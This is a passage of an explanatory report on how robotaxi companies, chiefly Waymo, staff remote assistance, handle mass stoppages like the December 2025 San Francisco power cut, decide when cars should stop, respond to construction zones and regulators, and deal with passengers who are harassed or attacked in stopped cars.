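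Markey is more moderate than some of his office's language. When Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations, he wrote that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He wants federal oversight of their qualifications, working practices and connections.

### Long shifts

Remote assistance can be tiring. An operator may wait a long time for a request on a quiet night and then have to concentrate immediately, while on a busy day requests may arrive one after another, each with a different street to understand.

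The companies organise this work differently. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts and leave their workstations for lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's agents actively work just under seven hours a day and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours in the seat and work no more than five days in a row, and software checks whether they are paying attention. Waymo's shifts last about nine hours, and one runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Its agents can log out when they are tired, and the system reassigns their work.

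Being able to log out helps only if enough colleagues remain to take over. A tired agent may also be reluctant to leave during an emergency, when the queue is longest and a mistake could do the most harm.

California allows remote drivers of heavy vehicles to drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty. It has no equivalent limit for remote drivers of robotaxis. Taxi drivers may not drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. The robotaxi companies' own limits are mostly stricter than this, but the companies can change them.

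There is little evidence about which schedule works best. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on handling several cars, leaves the effect of long periods at the desk to later research. Its participants were mostly young, and the researchers also call for studies with older people.

### How many cars can one person help?

*Introducing ROADS* gave 23 people simulated requests from automated cars that had reached road works. The requests could overlap, so participants sometimes had to handle several cars at once, and the researchers compared ways of guiding them.

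The researchers describe their results as a baseline for a best case. The simulated street was fairly straight, road conditions were ideal and there was no network delay. Every request also concerned the same kind of problem, so participants could improve with practice, whereas a real operator might have to deal with a blocked lane, then a collision, then a frightened passenger.

Companies need far fewer remote operators than cars because most cars need no help at any given moment. According to Waymo's February 2026 figures, about 70 agents were on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Each agent actually had fewer cars to help because some were parked, charging or under repair. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 employees if each works 40 hours a week, though some news reports described the 70 as Waymo's entire remote workforce.

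This kind of staffing works when cars run into problems independently. A blocked lane in Phoenix does not make another one more likely in Austin, so the total number of requests stays fairly predictable. But a power cut can give hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

When nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars waited at dead traffic lights for a remote agent's confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. With hundreds of cars in the affected area, the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

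Suppose 70 agents each take a minute to answer a request, and 100 requests arrive every minute. Even if the agents work perfectly, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait almost nine minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give.

The number of agents may not fully explain the backlog, however. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had taken a minute of an agent's time, 70 agents could have handled them all in under two hours. The requests bunched in the early evening, some agents would have been helping cars in other cities or lacked the right certification, and cars that never got across would have added requests. But the estimate is low enough to suggest that the way Waymo managed the queue also mattered.

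Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the power cut. He has seen companies handle excess requests with poor systems for ranking and assigning them, and he warned that this can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. In San Francisco some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who helped the second car in a line before the first would have achieved nothing. Smith was speculating about the cause, and Waymo has not released the data needed to test his explanation.

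In Fortune (2025), Koopman blamed the episode on operational management rather than the cars' software. This is mostly fair, although the software's need for confirmation created the work that the operation could not handle.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which several accounts misreported as over 1,500 stranded robotaxis. Only 829 of its cars were in the area at any point. The city's records give a better idea of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, in one case holding up a vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency believes many incidents went unrecorded because city staff were busy with the emergency.

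Waymo's telephone line for first responders was also overwhelmed. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already dealing with about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual.

An ambulance sent out at 5.14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5.28 to have the car moved and again at 5.55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Elsewhere, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. A dispatcher called at 5.43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

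The city received the most reports between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars were still on the road after paid rides ended because they had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot. First responders documented moving stranded cars in at least four incidents, twice as many as Waymo knew about.

Waymo had also had an earlier warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

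Agents could still reach the cars during the power cut. If the mobile network had failed too, a car waiting for confirmation would have received no answer, however many agents Waymo had on duty. An earthquake could easily cause both failures at once.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo could tell its cars when an area had no power, and had added an automatic alert for staff when questions about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. These changes should work well in another power cut, but would help much less in an emergency that led to different questions.

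At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, could not say how many people it had added. Cooper also would not commit to letting city officials send warnings to avoid emergency scenes directly into Waymo's software, as they had wanted. One supervisor objected to relying on operators in the Philippines during a local disaster. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, replied that their location had made no difference in December. He was probably right, because cars were waiting minutes for an answer and the slower connection added only a fraction of a second.

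Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. That addresses the weakness Smith had suspected. But according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and, when they are close to their limit, can put fewer robotaxis into service, call in more staff or move work to another centre. In December, Waymo had no automatic alert for a surge in its operators' workload, and it took almost an hour to suspend rides after one began. Reducing the number of cars early would cost a company some fares, but it would work even when nobody had foreseen the problem.

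At its February ratio of agents to cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty for the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027. It expects to need fewer per car as the software improves, which is plausible for everyday requests. Emergencies are harder to plan for, because a single blackout affects more cars when the fleet is larger. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. This rule should prevent another 53-minute wait, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait at a junction for an agent.

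## When should a driverless car be stopped, and when does stopping add danger?

A robotaxi may be stopped by its software, by a remote operator or at a passenger's request. The software monitors the car's sensors and computers as well as the road. If the car cannot continue, the software tries to bring it to a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. According to the California State Assembly, the state's April 2026 rules require each company to explain how its cars reach that condition, and how they make a controlled stop when a failure is too serious for the driving system to reach it.

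An accident in California in October 2021 shows why the second explanation matters. A check in a test car belonging to the robotaxi company Pony.ai wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a fault in the car's location, and shut down the driving system without stopping the car. Within 2.5 seconds the car crashed, hitting a centre divider and a traffic sign.

California also requires remote assistants and remote drivers to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and to immobilise it, meaning to halt it deliberately from a distance. Under the state's rules, assistance includes telling the software to fall back to a minimal risk condition, so an operator who cannot steer or brake can still order the software to stop the car.

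Passengers have less power. In a Waymo car, they can press a button to request that it pull over, but the software chooses where. They can also contact support through the car or the app. As of 2024, Waymo's advice on interrupted rides was to stay in the car with seat belts fastened after an unexpected stop, and not to touch the steering wheel or pedals.

### Three places to stop

A car can stop in its lane, pull over to the side, or drive on and end the trip somewhere safer. Each option requires the car to do more than the one before.

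| Where the car stops | What the car must still be able to do | When this makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake | The software may be driving dangerously, or someone may be under the car | Traffic coming from behind |
| At the roadside | Find a space, change lanes and steer into it | The car has a minor fault, or a passenger wants to get out | A collision on the way, or too little room at the edge |
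| At a safer place further on | Drive normally for some minutes | The car works, but the place or the people nearby are dangerous | Passengers wait longer to get out |

Whether a driverless car should stop depends mainly on what has gone wrong. A quick stop is usually best if the software is misreading the road, since every extra metre adds risk, but driving on may be much safer if the software is working well and the danger is outside the car.

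A car braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph and almost 100 metres from 70 mph. A driver following at 65 mph who takes a second to react needs nearly 115 metres to stop when braking at the same rate. On a busy freeway, many drivers leave far less room than that.

A confused car may also choose badly among these places. 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, a blog post about a Waymo car that stalled near traffic cones in Arizona in 2021, criticises the car for waiting in the middle of a side street and then on the line between two lanes. It argues that remote driving would have been less risky than what happened, and that a confused car should look for a spot where it can wait without blocking traffic. That is good advice for a car that can still see where it is going, but a car that has misread the cones may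 also misjudge which spot is safe.

### Where standing still is dangerous

The usual objection to stopping in a live lane is that another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the driverless and test-car crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. That figure does not show how many followed an unnecessary stop. But in 2023 NHTSA investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, over hard braking that had led to several rear-end collisions. It closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise corrected its software.

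California now collects some evidence on both problems. Companies with a testing permit must report sharp braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. All permit holders must report immobilisations, defined as stops in a live lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. For each one, they must report how long it lasted, what they tried before someone took over, and whether the car was on rail tracks, in the way of an emergency vehicle, or one of several of the company's cars stuck at the same time.

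The case for moving a car is clearest on rail tracks, because a train cannot steer round it and may need far more distance to stop than the driver can see ahead. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck between railway crossings. If a car on the rails cannot move at once, its passengers should get out and away from the track, despite the general advice to keep their belts on.

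If a driverless car is on fire, it should stop immediately and let everyone out, even in a traffic lane. If a building or hillside next to the road is burning, a working car should keep going. A rule to stop whenever the car detects smoke would be right in the first case but dangerous in the second.

A driverless car needs to stop before it reaches floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 cars. As an interim measure, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This was sensible, because a car that never approaches the water does not have to judge its depth, and a remote operator does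 not have to choose between leaving passengers in rising water and sending the car through it.

A car that has come to a stable stop on an ambulance route can still endanger someone far away who is waiting for the ambulance. This happened during the San Francisco power cut and in Austin, where a police officer drove a Waymo car out of an ambulance's way.

### Cruise and the stop that did not last

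The best-known failure after a stop happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove away. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car's software triggered the move. Cruise explained, when it recalled the software the following month, that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The software was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision instead of staying put. It did not detect that the woman was underneath the car.

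Remote staff did not steer the car or order it to pull over, and they had very little time to intervene. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in less than five seconds. In that time an operator would have had to receive the pictures, understand them and send an order to stop.

Other people at Cruise made the aftermath worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in the state, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi service.

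Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to many collisions, because it prevents a second crash from behind. But it is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is under it or trapped against it. After hitting a person, a car should normally stay where it is until someone has checked. A remote operator could check by using cameras that show the ground around the car, or by speaking to witnesses. If the cameras cannot show enough, the car should wait for someone to check in person. Blocking a lane for several minutes is better than risking dragging someone, as happened in San Francisco.

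### Elliot Slade's ride

In May 2026, a Waymo car taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée home to San Francisco entered a construction zone on Highway 101, and the danger this time was that it kept driving.

Slade told ABC7 Los Angeles, in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), that the lanes began to merge about five minutes into the trip. He said the car tried to change lanes, then drove through the cones and accelerated. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". Slade put the speed at 70 mph and the time at about 20 seconds. If both figures are right, the car covered roughly 600 metres of a road where people might have been working.

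He and his fiancée could do very little. "You can't jump into the seat," he said in an interview quoted in News Times' *20 seconds of terror* (2026). "No one was picking up." He also felt they could not open the door, which would have been extremely dangerous at that speed anyway. If they had asked the car to pull over, the same software that had driven through the cones would have chosen where to stop.

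A Waymo representative spoke to the passengers only after the car had eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood, according to Slade's account in Tangermann's *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police*. The representative said it had looked stressful from what she could see, asked what they wanted to do next, and offered to let them continue the journey. They refused and took an Uber home.

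Her remark suggests that Waymo staff had seen at least some of the ride, live or in a recording. It does not show whether anyone tried to intervene or whether the software chose the exit by itself. The car probably stopped in a better place than the construction lane, where braking hard among lorries and workers could have caused a crash and getting out would have put the couple on foot in a work zone. But it should first have slowed down sharply, since it could have reached the exit at a much lower speed.

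### Can an operator catch a mistake the software has missed?

Waymo's remote assistants wait for the car to send a request. That works when the software detects that it is uncertain, but Slade's car drove through cones and sped up, which suggests that it was not waiting for advice.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two explanations for this kind of mistake. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and at other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In either case, it could assign high confidence to the wrong decision and send no request.

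Watching every car continuously would solve part of this problem, but it would need many more people and might still be too slow. During a 20-second event, someone would have to notice the mistake, decide what to do and send an instruction while the car travelled at about 31 metres a second. Police at the roadside would also struggle to act in time. Under California's rule of July 2026, they can reach the company's emergency line within 30 seconds, but by then Slade's car would already have been leaving the zone.

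An alert that does not depend on the software's confidence would be more useful. For example, a separate system could compare each car's position with a list of planned closures and alert an operator when a car enters a closed area. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 Los Angeles that transport agencies already send construction data to exchanges that connect to vehicles. A siren behind the car or a call from a passenger could also trigger an alert.

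Passengers often notice a problem first, but calling for help works only if they reach someone who can act. Fortune (2025) reported that Mike Johns was in a Waymo car that kept driving in circles in a car park, and that a support agent could do little to stop it. Crawford, a passenger in Austin, told support that his car was on the wrong side of the road near a construction zone. Motor1 reported that the agent tried to transfer him to a colleague, who then seemed unable to hear him. Crawford wrote that it took more than five minutes to reach someone who could help.

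These are cases that passengers chose to publicise, so they do not show how well support usually works. But they do show that the person who answers a passenger may not be able to stop the car. Letting that person order a controlled stop or a lower speed would save minutes, though Waymo would need to guard against prank calls and panicked requests to stop in a fast lane.

Waymo's recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also accepted that the software would not always keep cars out, and made more remote assistance available for those that had entered a zone.

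### California takes Waymo off the freeway

One Waymo car mistakenly entered a planned freeway closure in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and cars did so five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into active work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Slade, who posted about his ride the next day, was probably in one of those cars.

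Waymo stopped freeway driving, decided on the recall in June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo's cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

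The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department cited both November incidents and noted that they had happened after earlier restrictions and corrections.

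Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also points to its general safety record, including a claimed 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. That record is relevant to whether people should use robotaxis at all, but it is a poor answer to the order, because an average over millions of miles on many kinds of road is weak evidence about the risk to a worker standing behind a row of cones.

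"Isolated" is also a poor description of at least 16 entries in seven months, 15 of which happened on just three days. Cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake at the same place. Remote staff may be too late to stop the first car that enters a closure, but they could close the road to all the others within minutes.

The order was relatively mild. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit if it broke the rules. Now it can restrict the roads, hours or number of cars. Waymo's ordinary city service has continued, and the company can keep testing its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

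Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The pause was still in place on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. California has not set a date for lifting its restriction, and will do so only after Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

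A planned withdrawal like this leaves nobody stranded, because cars finish their trips and future trips take other roads. An unplanned stop of many cars is much more dangerous. The main example outside the United States is the March 2026 stoppage of Baidu's cars in Wuhan. Any system that can halt a whole fleet needs similar care. If a company finds a serious fault, it should usually stop sending out more cars and let those on the road finish their trips or pull over, unless the fault makes even a short drive unsafe.

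### Stopping a car because of its passengers

Waymo also stops cars because of what passengers are doing, even when the car is driving normally. In July 2026 it pulled over a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police because two 15-year-old boys inside had been drinking and shooting gel beads from a toy gun. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) quotes the police as saying they had removed both boys safely.

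The car had stopped in a car park, out of traffic. Officers spoke to a Waymo representative through the car's communication system. A police spokesperson named Luna told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the boys "were not locked in" and could have left at any time. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's questions about how it learned of the boys' behaviour or whether it told them the car was pulling over.

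A more serious case followed in San Francisco on 4 September. Waymo detected what it called a violation of its terms "involving a firearm", pulled the car over in the Richmond District and alerted emergency services. Police arrived shortly before 4 a.m., found a homemade gun resembling an AR-style rifle and arrested a boy and a girl, according to Landymore (2026) in *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*.

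The safety argument for this stop is strong. A taxi driver who saw a rifle on the back seat would have good reason to stop and call the police. It should not be safer to carry an illegal weapon in a robotaxi just because there is no driver. Passengers riding with someone violent may also need outside help, especially if they cannot safely call for it themselves.

The case for stopping the boys in San Mateo is weaker but still reasonable. Shooting beads from a moving car could startle a cyclist or make someone think the gun was real. But if the boys had only been drinking, a warning over the loudspeaker or a call to a parent would probably have been a better first step. Police should not end up routinely enforcing a company's rules about behaviour in its cars.

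Camera surveillance also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Passengers may have private conversations, carry medicine or travel to places they would not want a company to know about. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) treated the San Mateo stop as part of a wider dispute about video from driverless cars, and some commenters on the police department's post raised the same concern. Recordings from thousands of cars are much more intrusive than one taxi driver's memory of what happened in the back seat.

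Stopping a car by mistake could be dangerous. San Francisco police described their response in the September case as a "high-risk vehicle stop". In such stops, American officers often draw their guns and order people out of the car. If someone watching a camera feed mistook a toy, a tripod or a film prop for a rifle, innocent passengers could face armed police without knowing why their car had stopped. They might reach for a phone or try to run.

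Unlocked doors reduce but do not remove the risk that a company will wrongly detain someone. Passengers cannot leave until the car stops, and they may not realise the doors will open. Waymo could reduce the danger by having a trained person check the video before calling the police, and by telling the dispatcher how certain that person is. It should normally tell passengers that the car is stopping and that they can leave. If a passenger is armed, it may be safer to wait until the police decide what to say.

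Sleeping passengers are a different problem, because they have broken no law and may be fine. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar's late ride home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. He remembered soft music playing, then firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

On camera, a sleeping passenger can look much like one who has overdosed or had a stroke. Ignoring an unconscious passenger could be fatal, but an unnecessary call wastes an ambulance crew's time and frightens the passenger. It therefore makes sense to try waking the passenger first, using the speakers, the lights and a call to their phone, and to call for medical help only if they do not respond. The car should wait somewhere legal and easy for an ambulance to reach. The request should go to medical crews, with a clear explanation that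 the passenger is unresponsive, so that armed officers do not arrive expecting a crime.

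## What has happened when people blocked or attacked an occupied car?

A robotaxi will not drive at a person standing in front of it, even if that person is trying to frighten the passengers. Since early 2024, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles have described sitting in stopped Waymo cars while people outside harassed or attacked them. Nearly all the evidence comes from the riders, who filmed what happened or told reporters about it. The table lists the six best-documented cases.

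| Riders | Place and date | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Moreno and his husband | San Francisco, 3 February 2024 | Some minutes | The man walked away |
| Amina Green | Mission Street, San Francisco, late September 2024 | A few minutes | The men left, and the car drove on after she contacted support |
| An unnamed rider | Market and Sanchez streets, San Francisco, last three months of 2024 | Brief | A man with a knife walked away |
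| Anders Sorman-Nilsson | Los Angeles, before late March 2026 | Unclear | He kept the doors shut |
| Doug Fulop and two others | San Francisco, January 2026 | About six minutes | The attacker moved away, and the car drove off |
| Sherman Watson | Pierce and Lombard streets, San Francisco, 9 May 2026 | About ten minutes | Smashed windows and a possible cut from the glass |

### Doug Fulop's ride

Fulop described his ride in a New York Times article in March 2026, which also appeared in The Star as *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). A man punched the car's windows and screamed at the three passengers for "giving money to a robot", according to the local news site SFist. He tried to open the locked doors and said he wanted to kill the passengers. Fulop did not think the man was on drugs or otherwise impaired, only extremely angry at the car.

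Getting out and running seemed too dangerous with the man at the doors, so the passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them to stay inside and said it would not manually direct the car away if someone was standing near it. Fulop could not drive the car himself either.

Onlookers gathered, and some seemed to be cheering the attacker on. After about six minutes he became distracted and moved far enough from the car for it to drive off by itself. The police arrived later and confirmed Fulop's account.

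The passengers got away because the attacker briefly lost interest in the car. Neither their calls nor Waymo's staff distracted him. The doors and windows kept him out, but Fulop thinks this was partly luck. Fulop is sure the attacker would eventually have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of alternating.

### Sherman Watson's ride

Four months later, two men stopped another car at a traffic light in the Marina district late at night, climbed on it and smashed its windows. Watson, who was in the front passenger seat, asked support to move the car, but support declined, according to *Incident 1599* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. The entry summarises a San Francisco Chronicle article. Watson feared the men would kill him, and he later sought therapy.

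Watson also had no way to sound the horn, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo's safety plan lists the horn and loudspeaker warnings among the company's own responses to hostile people, but neither Barmann nor the database mentions staff using them during the ten-minute attack.

Watson then asked Waymo for the car's video of the attack. The company refused, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. San Francisco police classed the incident as "malicious mischief", which in effect made Watson a witness to damage to somebody else's car. According to Barmann, police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. The authorities are sometimes stricter. In 2025 a San Francisco man faced felony vandalism charges over four alleged attacks on Waymo cars.

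### Harassment, a knife and five people on e-bikes

The earlier cases were less violent. In one, Moreno and his husband were a couple of minutes into their ride on a dark, very wet night when a man interfered with their car and it stayed where it was. They did not know whether it was safe to get out. Moreno pressed the support button, and Waymo's staff spoke to them. The man left some minutes later.

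Green's car had stopped at a red light when a man stood in front of it. He left and came back with a friend, and the two demanded her phone number while she told them to get out of the way. The car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. She told KQED she was afraid that more men would crowd around.

The car stayed still even after the men had gone. Green pressed the support button, and the staff already seemed to know about the problem. They asked whether she was all right and whether she wanted the police. She did not, and the car set off. Waymo called again as she neared her destination and once more hours later, and promised her a free ride. This was reasonably good service, but it came after the men had left on their own.

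The knife incident followed within about three months. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a video that the rider posted on Reddit. A man pawed at the door handle of the stopped car, muttering, and knocked on the window. When the rider shouted at him to go away, he took out a knife, waved it briefly, shrugged and left. The article gives no exact date, but it places the video after Green's ride and in the year Waymo started its Los Angeles service, 2024.

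In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded the car carrying Sorman-Nilsson, a writer and speaker on technology. They banged on the windows, tried to open the doors and demanded that he let them in, but he refused. Of the six cases, this may be the closest to an attempted robbery.

Other videos from 2024 show people painting graffiti on occupied cars. In one, a man sits in the front with his dog while taggers paint the outside. In another, three women scream as vandals spray-paint their car.

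### Is it safer to stay inside?

Waymo told Moreno in an email that riders should stay in the car when a pedestrian attacks it, until a team member arrives or "there's an urgent need to exit". *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) reproduces the email. Waymo also told Pena that staying inside is "often the safest thing to do".

Several of these cases support the advice. The man with the knife could not reach the rider through a closed window, and Fulop's attacker never got in. Getting out can also leave people worse off. Gazetteer SF mentions a video of men jumping on and off a stopped Waymo car. The bystander who filmed it said the women inside got out and were then locked out, on the street with the men they had been trying to escape.

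But the advice to stay inside depends on the glass holding, and Watson's windscreen was shattering in front of him. Waymo's exception for an "urgent need to exit" seems to cover that, though getting out would have put him next to two violent men. A general instruction cannot settle whether a rider in that position should stay or leave. A support agent who could see the street could at least tell the rider which side of the car was clear, or whether the police were close.

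Waiting for a roadside worker is less useful in an attack than in a breakdown. The attack may end before the worker arrives, and a worker who arrives during it would have to get past the attacker to reach the driver's seat. Fulop's attacker had stopped attacking the car before even the police arrived.

### Did support refuse because of a rule or a technical limit?

Waymo's reported answer to Fulop sounds like a rule rather than a technical limit, because a person standing near the car would not have mattered if staff had no way to move it. The account of Watson's ride also suggests a rule, since it says that support declined to move the car, not that it was unable to.

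The wording is weak evidence, however, because riders were recalling conversations they had while frightened, and journalists then retold them. In its commentary on the Fulop case, The Autopian, a car website, wrote that nobody *could* instruct the car to move with a person nearby, whereas the Times article reported Waymo as saying it *would not*. Gazetteer SF asked Waymo in 2024 how much control its remote operators have over a car, but got no reply.

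Waymo's operators are also limited technically, because they can only propose a path, which the software should reject if it comes too close to a person. If support had agreed to help Fulop, an operator might have proposed a way out and the car might still have stayed where it was. The company's tool for moving a car off a fast road at 2 mph would hardly have helped either, since the attacker could have kept up on foot.

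The most likely explanation is that Waymo has a rule against trying, and its software would often have blocked the attempt anyway. The rule would matter most when the attacker was beside the car and the road ahead was clear. Fulop's attacker moved from window to window, so there may have been moments when the software would have accepted a path forward. Waymo has not explained how close a person must be for the rule to apply, or whether it matters if the person is in front of the car or behind it.

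A more recent case suggests that remote help can also be too slow. On 18 November 2026 a Waymo car stopped in a flooded traffic lane in San Francisco, and its passenger waited about 30 minutes for staff to move it remotely, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. The entry does not specify whether staff would have advised the software or moved the car more directly. The wait was about five times as long as the attack on Fulop's car, so dropping the rule would do little for threatened riders unless staff also helped them before other riders.

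### What the riders concluded

Fulop wants the policy changed. He told the Times, "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," and has stopped using Waymo at night. The rider who filmed the knife wrote that they felt a bit helpless without a driver who could have "floored the gas". Moreno also felt he had no control, whereas on foot he could have run away, but he blamed the city's problems rather than Waymo.

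Sorman-Nilsson felt safer than he would have with a taxi driver, because the car's cameras were recording everything and he thought a human driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone to make the group leave. Green has been anxious about driving since a serious crash in childhood and had looked forward to driverless cars for years. She remained a fan and said she might ride in one again, but suggested that Waymo keep its cars away from streets where such encounters are more likely, including parts of the Tenderloin and SoMa districts.

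These riders disagree partly because they have different drivers in mind. Fulop and the knife victim imagine a driver who gets them out of trouble, while Sorman-Nilsson imagines one who makes it worse, and both kinds exist. The severity of the attacks doesn't explain the disagreement, because people also tried to get in through the doors of Sorman-Nilsson's car.

His point about cameras is weaker than it looks, given Watson's experience. Cameras may deter an attacker who notices them and cares about being caught, but the two men in the Marina kept going for about ten minutes. Watson could not get the video afterwards, so it was no use to him.

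### How common are these attacks?

Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" after Green's ride, noting that it was giving about 100,000 rides a week. It used the same phrase about the graffiti attacks that September, in a statement quoted in The Autopian's *Creepy Video Shows Men Block Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*. Neither statement included a count of incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate per trip.

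The description could well be accurate, and the problem could still be serious. If one ride in a million involved an attack like Fulop's or Watson's, there would be about 20 attacks a year at the 400,000 rides a week that Waymo reported in February 2026. There would be nearly 140 if 20,000 cars each gave as many rides as Waymo's did then. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, but it shows why Koopman, the safety specialist who disputes Waymo's account of remote assistance, told Gazetteer SF that this was "a scaling issue".

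Published cases are a poor guide to how common or how serious these incidents are. Many probably never become public, and riders are more likely to post a video of a frightening ride than a merely unpleasant one, which makes the typical incident look worse than it is. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has blocked Waymo cars and thrown eggs at them about 30 times since the service opened in September 2026. The public learned the scale of his actions in late November, when the Denver Post obtained a police report.

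Denver also shows how much one person can raise the local rate, with seven of the incidents happening in October alone. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the district attorney's office did not bring charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime. However, Waymo put its losses at roughly $2,000, and the police were collecting evidence of possible damage. Stumpf and Tangermann do not mention whether anyone was riding in the cars, but a passenger in a blocked car might well have been frightened even if the eggs did no damage.

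Attacks on empty cars should be counted separately, because including them would exaggerate the danger to riders. The most destructive came on 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration enforcement, when people smashed and slashed five Waymo cars and set three of them on fire. All five were empty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Such attacks do still show how much damage a crowd can do to a car that doesn't drive away.

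California's new reports on stopped cars leave out stops that end with the car driving off by itself, so they will not fill the gap. They would omit a stop like Fulop's, which ended that way, no matter how long it lasted or what happened to the people inside. Waymo could produce better figures from its support calls, since the riders in most of these cases spoke to its staff.

Injuries and robberies appear to be much rarer than threats. In late 2024 Gazetteer SF looked for reports of robotaxi passengers being violently assaulted or robbed and found none. In the six cases above, the closest thing to an injury was Watson's possible cut, and nobody was robbed. This is only partly reassuring, because Fulop's and Watson's attackers could easily have done much worse.

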